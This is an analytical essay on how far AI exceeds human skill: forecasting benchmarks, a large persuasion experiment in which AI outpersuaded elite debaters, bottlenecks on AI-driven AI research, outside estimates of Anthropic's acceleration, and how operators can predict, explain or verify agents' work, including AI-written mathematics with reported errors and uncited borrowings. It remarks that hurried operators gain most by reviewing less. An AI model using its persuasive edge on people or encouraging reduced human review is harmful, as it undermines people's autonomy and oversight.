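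Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *Not So Fast* that a high rank on ForecastBench may partly reflect copying. About half of the benchmark's question types come from prediction platforms, and entrants can see the current market price for these questions. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, compared the entrants with those prices and found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August had done worse than the price they were given. After allowing for the number of statistical tests, none had reliably beaten it. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecaster median.

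An entrant that only repeated the market price would therefore have done about as well as anyone. Market prices may already be about as accurate as forecasts can get, or there may be room for improvement that neither people nor AI have found. Trading profits are some evidence of such room. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. But that was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the luckiest of many traders would look highly skilled even if they weren't. FutureSearch, another AI forecasting company, had made a more ordinary 6% on $100,000 since June.

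Evidence so far shows that AI forecasts about as well as trained humans, and perhaps slightly better in some tournaments, but not meaningfully better than a well-equipped team. It is therefore too strong to call this prediction falsified. But similar scores aren't evidence of a ceiling either, because a steadily improving AI would also match humans for a time before surpassing them. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation will be much more convincing if AI stays at the human level for several years.

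AI forecasting is already much cheaper than human forecasting. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. An operator who can spend only $100 on a question will probably get a better answer from AI.

This may not hold for the questions operators most need answered, which are usually about what will happen if they take a particular action. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and that experts still thought it was behind top superforecasters. Nobody has yet rigorously tested how AI compares with people on forecasts several years ahead.

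### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

The evidence for room above human skill is much stronger in persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

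The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The best debaters could win £1,000, and they also earned a bonus for each conversation based on how well they did against the AI. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the policies and spent an average of eight paid hours researching them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead, in points |
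|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their score rose slightly afterwards, but the change was not statistically significant. The AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 points when they were compared only with the AI in the same experiment. By the same method, it had led the debaters by 6.0 points before coaching. In the first two experiments, no individual persuader's estimated score was higher than the AI's average. The AI's lead was also smaller among participants who already agreed with the policy, perhaps because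 their ratings had less room to rise.

Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the AI's advantage came from its speed. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at the debaters' pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Under these limits, the AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups in these experiments, the number of claims closely predicted how persuasive a group was, and was a better predictor than the number of accurate claims.

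The experiment may have slightly exaggerated the AI's advantage from speed. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages, and the persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaigner who could paste in prepared answers might close some of the gap. The conversations were also between strangers and over text, so the results may not apply to persuasion by a friend or a doctor, or to people talking face to face.

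Most of the effect had faded when the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence is clear, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

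None of this tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction as they wrote it. People lose nothing by changing their opinion about a policy, and someone who gives 20 pence to Save the Children may want to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to an earlier study, in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity voluntarily. To test the prediction, researchers would have to persuade people to do something that harms them, and few ethics committees would approve such a study.

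The results do count against the reasoning behind the prediction. The AI changed opinions by about 13 points and elite debaters by 8.3 on the same policies, which could not have happened if skilled persuaders were already near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that human slowness seldom matters, yet it appears to explain the AI's whole lead over the coached debaters. They could reply that slow writing is one of the minor weaknesses they wanted to allow for, since people did as well as the AI at equal speed. That would save their claim about human skill, but it would not help a canvasser competing with an AI that has no limit on its writing speed. In May 2026, before these results came out, Kapoor and Narayanan defended their wider thesis in a newsletter also called *AI as Normal Technology*, but their arguments there concerned jobs and the misuse of AI.

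## Compute, experiments and time as limits

A task can leave plenty of room above human skill and still be too expensive or too slow for an agent to learn. The cost and the time depend on different things:

cost of learning = attempts × (computing per attempt + price of finding out how it went)

time to learn = rounds × (time to do the work + time to wait for the result)

A round is a batch of attempts that the agent makes before it sees any results. Money buys more attempts per round, but it does not shorten the wait for results.

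Suppose an agent designs batteries, and testing how fast each new battery wears out takes 13 weeks. A chemist who spends another week planning each round completes 3.7 rounds a year. An agent that plans in seconds completes 4, so it gains experience only slightly faster. Research can have the same problem. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is hard to teach an agent through reinforcement learning because success is slow to confirm.

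### What experience costs

Computing keeps getting cheaper, but waiting does not keep getting shorter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a training run that costs $90 million today would cost about $3.3 million in three years on the same chips. Whether a budget covers enough experience for an agent therefore depends partly on the year. Smaller projects may benefit less. One study the paper cites found that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

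By one estimate in the same paper, the final training run took only 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024. The other 90% went to experiments and to training that did not directly contribute to a released model.

Agents have to repeat some of their learning, because what they learn within a run is lost unless somebody saves it. Suppose a new employee needs 40 hours to get to know a company's systems and then 4 hours for each job. An agent needs 3 hours to find out what matters for each job and 2 hours to do it, then forgets everything. After n jobs, the employee has spent 40 + 4n hours and the agent 5n. The agent's total is lower for the first 39 jobs, equal after 40, and higher from then on.

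If good notes cut the agent's 3 hours to half an hour, the employee would never catch up. The company could also train the agent on records of its past jobs. This costs more but gives every copy of the agent the same experience, while each new employee would need another 40 hours. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) mentions writing, printing and digital networks as earlier ways of sharing knowledge that left people less to work out again for themselves.

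### The bottleneck rule

Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which 80 are work that an agent can do ten times faster and 20 are spent waiting for experiments. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which makes it 3.6 times faster. In general, if a share p of the time shrinks by a factor of s and the rest stays the same,

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows, p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p). For p = 0.8, the limit is 5, however fast the agent becomes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

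| Share of the project the agent speeds up | Agent 10 times faster | Agent 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

The limit holds only while the slow part takes the same time, and an agent may be able to shorten it. Suppose the 20 days consist of ten two-day experiments. An agent that chooses its experiments well and needs only five finishes in 18 days, 5.6 times faster than before. If it runs all ten at once, it finishes in 10 days, but it cannot use one result to choose the next experiment.

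An agent might also replace a slow experiment with a quick one. Batteries wear out faster when hot, so testing them hot could take three weeks instead of 13. But somebody first has to check that heat wears them out in the same way as normal use, which takes at least one slow test. Relying on a quick test that predicts the slow test's results badly can be worse than waiting.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to infer what has happened to the slow part. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they used to. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. The discussion of Kwa (2026) includes the case of engineers who used to spend half their time on work other than coding. If every line of code still needs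 the same amount of that work, they could at most double their output of code, even if coding took no time. An eightfold rise means that the other work per line has shrunk, or that the average line is worth less than it was.

Kwa rules out the second explanation by assuming that code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. When code takes almost no effort to write, people have good reason to write code they would not have bothered with before, so the assumption is doubtful. Anthropic itself calls the factor of eight "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

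### A model of AI that improves AI

These limits might loosen if the agent's task is to improve AI, because a more efficient way of training models lets the next agent gain more experience from the same compute. That agent may then find the next improvement sooner. But improvements tend to get harder to find, and progress keeps accelerating only if the agents' gains outweigh this growing difficulty.

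Cunningham and colleagues work out when it would. In their model, research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models add to research effort. They call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it keeps speeding up with no growth in staff or computing. In the version they compare with data, this happens when

r × a × c > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The other two terms are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The term c measures how capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, and a measures how research effort responds to capability. If the product of the three terms is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one after a pass through the loop.

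They take r to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Data from Epoch AI put c at about 6.5. The condition then becomes a > 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research effort by more than about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

The best available estimate of *a* is rough. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic's technical staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, research effort rose by about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. Staff would have needed to become about ten times as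 productive to reach it.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If they are right, 9% is too high as well. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* also calls it very unlikely that AI was as useful to Anthropic as having everyone do everything, including meetings, four times as fast.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%. The same survey would then suggest that a self-sustaining acceleration had begun. Faster growth in research effort could lower r and raise the threshold. One possible sign of such growth is OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold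 in six months. The calculation is more useful for showing what companies would need to measure than for deciding whether the threshold has been crossed. Cunningham and colleagues expect a to be rising either way.

Their model also includes a version of the bottleneck rule. If training a model involves two processes whose compute adds together, and agents can improve only one of them, the other eventually uses nearly all the compute. Progress is then fast at first but stalls. This is quite likely, because agents are better at improvements that a computer can check quickly, such as making code run faster, than at designing new kinds of network. Some improvements are also limited in size. Code that already uses a chip at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

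A lack of computing power could hold back the whole loop. Some algorithms help only in very large training runs, so an agent could discover them long before anyone has the chips to use them. More capable models bring in money for more chips, but power supplies, investors and local opposition limit how fast companies can build data centres. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local objections.

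### What Anthropic has measured

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company used its own models to make these ratings. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extends the trend to Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027. His projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter of it was.

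The 26% share of work also doesn't measure speed. If that work accounted for 26% of the total time and Claude did it instantly, the bottleneck rule would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of 1.35. Any larger gain would have to come from work that people still lead.

Anthropic also compared Claude with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research project, and Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time. In Anthropic's test of making training code run faster, Tom's Hardware reports, models reached about three times the original speed in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. The speedup depends heavily on the starting code, since METR's agents gained only about 1.5% on the NanoGPT code that volunteers had been improving for two years. Nobody outside Anthropic has audited Anthropic's figures.

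### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an independent measurement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at the company for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing, staff numbers, AI use and the scores of unreleased models. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

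Scores on the main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies partly on unreleased models, and thezvi points out that the acceleration is much less obvious in the scores of released models alone.

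METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing or data would hold Anthropic back significantly over the next twelve months. But it changed its mind about particular bottlenecks several times during the study and is not confident in this conclusion. Outsiders cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, removed METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

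Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. The concern is reasonable, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public and had an interest in how its progress looked.

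In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. But according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

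### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by expanding its training runs faster than before. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, mostly by assisting researchers, and that other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures for their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. The answers would still be consistent with a doubling of overall research speed. By the bottleneck rule, a company's research moves twice as fast if 55% of the process becomes 12 times faster and the rest does not change.

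The estimate of 80% has a more specific weakness. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used for training runs, but researchers also need computing for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula proposed by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

If AI doubles a company's effective labour while computing stays fixed, progress becomes 1.46 times faster, or twice as fast if the company also doubles its research computing. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to fund proportionally more experiments, and that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% when this is taken into account.

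Anthropic might not have bought the extra computing power if its researchers had been slower, so part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. The distinction matters more for predicting future progress, because if the supply of chips stopped growing, the part of the acceleration that depends on more experiments would stop too.

Unlike the bottleneck rule, Tadepalli's formula also sets no upper limit on the speed of progress when computing is fixed. With a thousand times as much labour and the same computing, it predicts progress 45 times as fast. Under the bottleneck rule, if experiments take up 20% of the time and cannot be shortened, progress can be at most five times as fast. The two differ on whether better thinking can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with data from AI companies, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as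 inconclusive.

The doubling itself is also in doubt. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Naam makes the same argument about time horizons. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal growth afterwards look like an acceleration. The evidence for some speed-up is fairly strong, but the factor of two is much less certain.

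Experiments on individual workers have not settled how much AI speeds up their work. METR used to measure productivity by randomly choosing which tasks developers could do with AI. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that this method has become unreliable because some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the study. The true speed-up was therefore probably larger than the raw data suggested. Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions. In a survey of technical workers by METR (2026), the typical respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who knew that people in earlier studies had overestimated the benefit, gave the lowest value estimates of any group.

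If agents keep speeding up research, their operators will become one of the slow steps. Suppose people spend 10% of a project's time reviewing the work, and agents make everything else 50 times faster. The project is then about 8.5 times faster, and review takes up 85% of its new, shorter duration. An operator in a hurry would save far more time by reviewing less than by buying a faster agent.

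## Predicting, explaining and checking an agent's work

The purpose of a review determines what an operator loses by doing less of it. People who say they understand an agent may mean that they can predict what it will do, explain why it did something, or check whether the result is right. An operator can have any one of these abilities without the other two.

An operator may be able to predict, explain or check an agent's work without being able to do the other two. Suppose hospital staff notice that an agent flags almost every X-ray from one old machine. They can predict that it will flag the next one, but they don't know why, and only a biopsy would show whether the flag is correct. Samuel could use his checkers program's look-ahead and printed weights to explain any move it made. But he could not have worked out the move himself during a game, and nobody could have told him whether it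 was the best one, because checkers was still unsolved. An operator who asks an agent for the two factors of a large number can check them by multiplying, without having predicted them or knowing how the agent found them.

### Whether a weaker player can predict a stronger one

In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Alan Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer aims for a clear picture of the machine's state at every step. He thought the teacher might still be able to predict the learning machine's behaviour to some extent, even without being able to explain it.

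An argument associated with Vernor Vinge and Eliezer Yudkowsky puts a limit on prediction too. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, met the problem as a novelist, since he could not work out what a character far more intelligent than himself would do. Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, applied the same idea to chess in essays from 2008. The argument goes like this:

1. The agent plays better than the operator when both have the same time.
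2. Suppose the operator could name, within that time, the move the agent would make in any position.
3. The operator could then make those moves in their own games.
4. Someone who makes the same moves in the same positions plays equally well.

Steps 2 to 4 imply that the operator plays as well as the agent, which contradicts step 1. An operator who plays worse must therefore mispredict some of the agent's moves.

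The same reasoning shows how often predictions must fail on a test. Suppose an agent answers 90% of the questions correctly and its operator, doing their best, answers 70%. If the operator predicted the agent's answers and handed those in instead, the two scores could differ only because of questions where the prediction was wrong. So

agent's score − operator's score ≤ share of wrong predictions

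and the operator must mispredict at least 20% of the answers. In a long game, a smaller share can be enough. An operator who predicts each move with 90% accuracy has only about a 1.5% chance of getting 40 moves in a row right, if the errors are independent, and one wrong move can lose the game.

Despite this argument, an operator can still predict a lot. A beginner watching KataGo play a friend can't predict where the next stone will go, but can be nearly certain who will win. Yudkowsky attributes this to the beginner knowing the program's goal and how good it is at reaching it. But that knowledge comes from past games, which can be misleading. Before the ring attack, almost anyone would have predicted that KataGo would beat Kellin Pelrine.

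When a task has one best answer, an operator who can find that answer can predict what the agent will do. A chess master can usually predict that a program will recapture a queen. The master's predictions fail in positions where the best move is hard to see, which is where the program gains most of its lead. A master who could always find the best move would predict every move correctly, but the program would then no longer be the better player.

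When a task has many equally good answers, an operator may be unable to predict which one an agent will choose, even if the two are equally able. Two equally skilled programmers, for example, rarely write the same code, and neither could predict the other's line by line. Failing to predict an agent's next step therefore doesn't show that the agent is better at the task.

The argument also fails if the predictor has more time than the agent. Samuel's program beat him, but he had its rules and weights, so he could in principle have predicted each of its moves by hand, given years instead of seconds. Wiener's warning was about that kind of delay.

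An operator with a copy of an agent can predict what the agent will do by running the copy first. This is consistent with the argument that anyone who can predict an agent's moves can play as well as it does, because the operator could simply play the copy's moves. But the copy has to receive the same inputs and random numbers as the agent. If a web search returns a different page the second time, the agent may do something the copy didn't.

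### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess from self-play alone, yet McGrath and colleagues could read many human chess concepts from its network (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2022). These concepts help people explain the program only where its ideas match their own. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero that people did not already have, and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

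They started from AlphaZero's search, which explores many lines of play and settles on one. For each position along a line, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, z, called its activations. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as another list of numbers, v, with as few non-zero entries as possible, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

z⁺ comes from the line AlphaZero chose, and z⁻ from a worse line it considered. The product v · z measures how strongly a position shows the concept, so the inequality v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ requires the chosen line to show it at least as strongly as the worse line at every step. If AlphaZero's plan is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. To find ideas that AlphaZero learned late, the researchers used positions where it chose a different move from a version of itself rated 75 Elo points lower.

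Many of the resulting concepts were familiar, or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues first kept only the teachable concepts, which removed 97.6% of them. For each concept, they looked for a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of those positions and tested it on others. The student improved far more than when it trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

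The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through the network, and the same number from grandmasters' games, and extracted the main patterns of activation in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns reproduced it more accurately than the grandmasters' patterns, no matter how many patterns they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original concepts. But because the filter relies on the grandmasters' games, an idea that they know but rarely use could pass as new.

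Each grandmaster then solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, but without explanation in words. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
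| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop, waits for a pawn to chase it away, and retreats to a square it could have moved to directly. The pawn's advance weakens the black king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position, but the same sacrifice loses if the pawn hasn't advanced. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the final square, as most players would. On this concept, the grandmaster went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

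The total rose from 25% to 47%, but the evidence is limited. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If the lessons had no effect and scores were as likely to rise as to fall, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would make luck a very unlikely explanation. But their published counts imply a standard error of at least 0.3 when it is calculated across the 13 concepts in the usual way. With that larger error, the gain is still probably real but much less certain.

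The study had no control group, so it is also hard to know what caused the gain. After seeing a dozen strange solutions, a player might start looking for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to it. A control group of grandmasters could have studied unrelated AlphaZero positions and taken the same final test. The researchers made this comparison with the student networks but not with people. The final puzzles may also have been slightly easier, because random allocation does not guarantee equal difficulty with so few puzzles.

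The scores may understate how much the players understood. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose another. They apparently saw the idea without predicting that AlphaZero would follow it. They seemed not to grasp one concept at all, which was to play for space instead of winning back lost material.

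The study is therefore good evidence that strong players can follow some of AlphaZero's plans once they see them, but weaker evidence that the players learned the particular concepts. It provides little evidence about the concepts that failed the filters. Schut and colleagues warn that even their descriptions of the concepts that passed may be incomplete.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

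Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. An operator can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 with one multiplication, but finding them by trying each prime number in turn takes 23 divisions. If the factors are primes of 300 digits each, a laptop can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no known method would let ordinary computers find them from their product in a human lifetime.

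It is much harder to check a claim that something does not exist than a claim that it does. If an agent proposes a delivery route of 40 kilometres, the operator can check the length by adding up the distances. But if the agent claims that no shorter route exists, the operator may have to search as hard as the agent did. Similarly, a program that passes a thousand tests may still have a fault that one more test would reveal.

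Nobody has proved that finding a solution must be harder than checking one, even for factoring. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns puzzles in which many logical conditions must hold at once. A proposed solution can be checked quickly, but under the hypothesis, the time needed to find one grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI published the model's output so that experts could start working out what it means. If the disproof is right, finding solutions is easier than most computer scientists assumed, though it could still be much harder than checking them.

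Mathematical proofs written for people can be hard to check, even though each step should follow from earlier ones, because they leave out many steps that the reader has to fill in. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI presented an internal model's attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. Scientific American reported that experts soon questioned several submitted solutions that had at first looked credible.

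### AI-written mathematics in 2026

Lean, which checks every step of a formal proof, removes most of this work. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results that an internal version of Astra found with about $2,000 worth of tokens. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean proof for each result. But Lean does not check for borrowed ideas. Scientific American reported that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had announced that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade.

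In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid motion. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then compared the Lean code with the paper and found that they did not match, so the proof in the paper is not the one that Lean checked. Hansen thinks that the code does solve the problem, but by a different argument. OpenAI says that its models may have found two separate proofs.

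The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. About 42% of the problems, roughly 156, came with a Lean proof of the main result. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 more, some to repair proofs and one to correct an outdated citation. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error. Three withdrawals out of 722 is a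 very low rate, but it reflects only the errors found within a day, when hardly anyone had read most of the manuscripts.

Errors can spread easily in a release like this because the manuscripts depend on one another. One claims that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, neither of which had been confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 73%.

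Mathematicians' first assessments varied widely. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he expects serious errors in some of those without a Lean proof. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found only seven relevant, and only one had a formal verification. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University thought some of the texts were so badly written that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the ones he looked at did better at citing other people's work. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the day of the release the start of a new era for mathematics.

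These assessments also cannot show how often the model is wrong. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems and published the 372 results it considered significant, about 9% of the total. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. It would also help to know how often the model produced a convincing but false proof, because an operator without a verifier would receive those mixed in with the correct ones.

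The strongest confirmation so far is for a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2. The model's 199-page paper proves the much weaker claim that none has a real part above 7/8, but earlier work had ruled out only a thin, narrowing sliver of the possible region. The result has a Lean proof, and an outsider has replicated the check. As Leech and colleagues point out, the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses the standard definition of the zeta function from Lean's library. This leaves little room for the statement to mean something other than the intended claim.

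### What a verified proof gives its reader

If the formal statement is right, a mathematician can use the theorem without reading those 199 pages or understanding the proof. Other researchers had already proved results that assumed a bound of this kind, and many of those results no longer need the assumption. Four other manuscripts in the release cite the paper, and later work has built on it.

However, someone who knows only that a theorem has been verified cannot tell whether the method used to prove it would work on a similar problem, or which steps could be improved. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions did better on new puzzles, and they could not have learned this from a list of correct moves for positions they would never see again. People have started to extract the method behind the zeta result. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts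 From An Unreleased Model* reports that people edited the paper to make it easier to read, and Leech and colleagues trace its main contribution to making two existing methods work together. This may take much longer for other papers. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems.

OpenAI's proof about Yang–Mills theory, which it announced on 26 October, is the most extreme case. Physicists use the theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and proving that it has a sound mathematical basis is another Millennium Prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists, brought together by OpenAI, said on 10 November that they were satisfied with the proof. They had checked that the Lean version, about a million lines of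 code, corresponded to the problem. But they said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof.

Their check is good evidence that the theorem is true, and outsiders need to trust the committee less now that it has published the Lean code. The proof settles only the first part of the prize problem. The other part, the mass gap, requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, guesses that this is still far off and believes that it would matter much more to physicists. A mathematician who understood the written proof might be able to judge whether its methods could help with the mass gap, but OpenAI had not released the written proof when the committee gave its verdict.

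## How much operators can follow in practice

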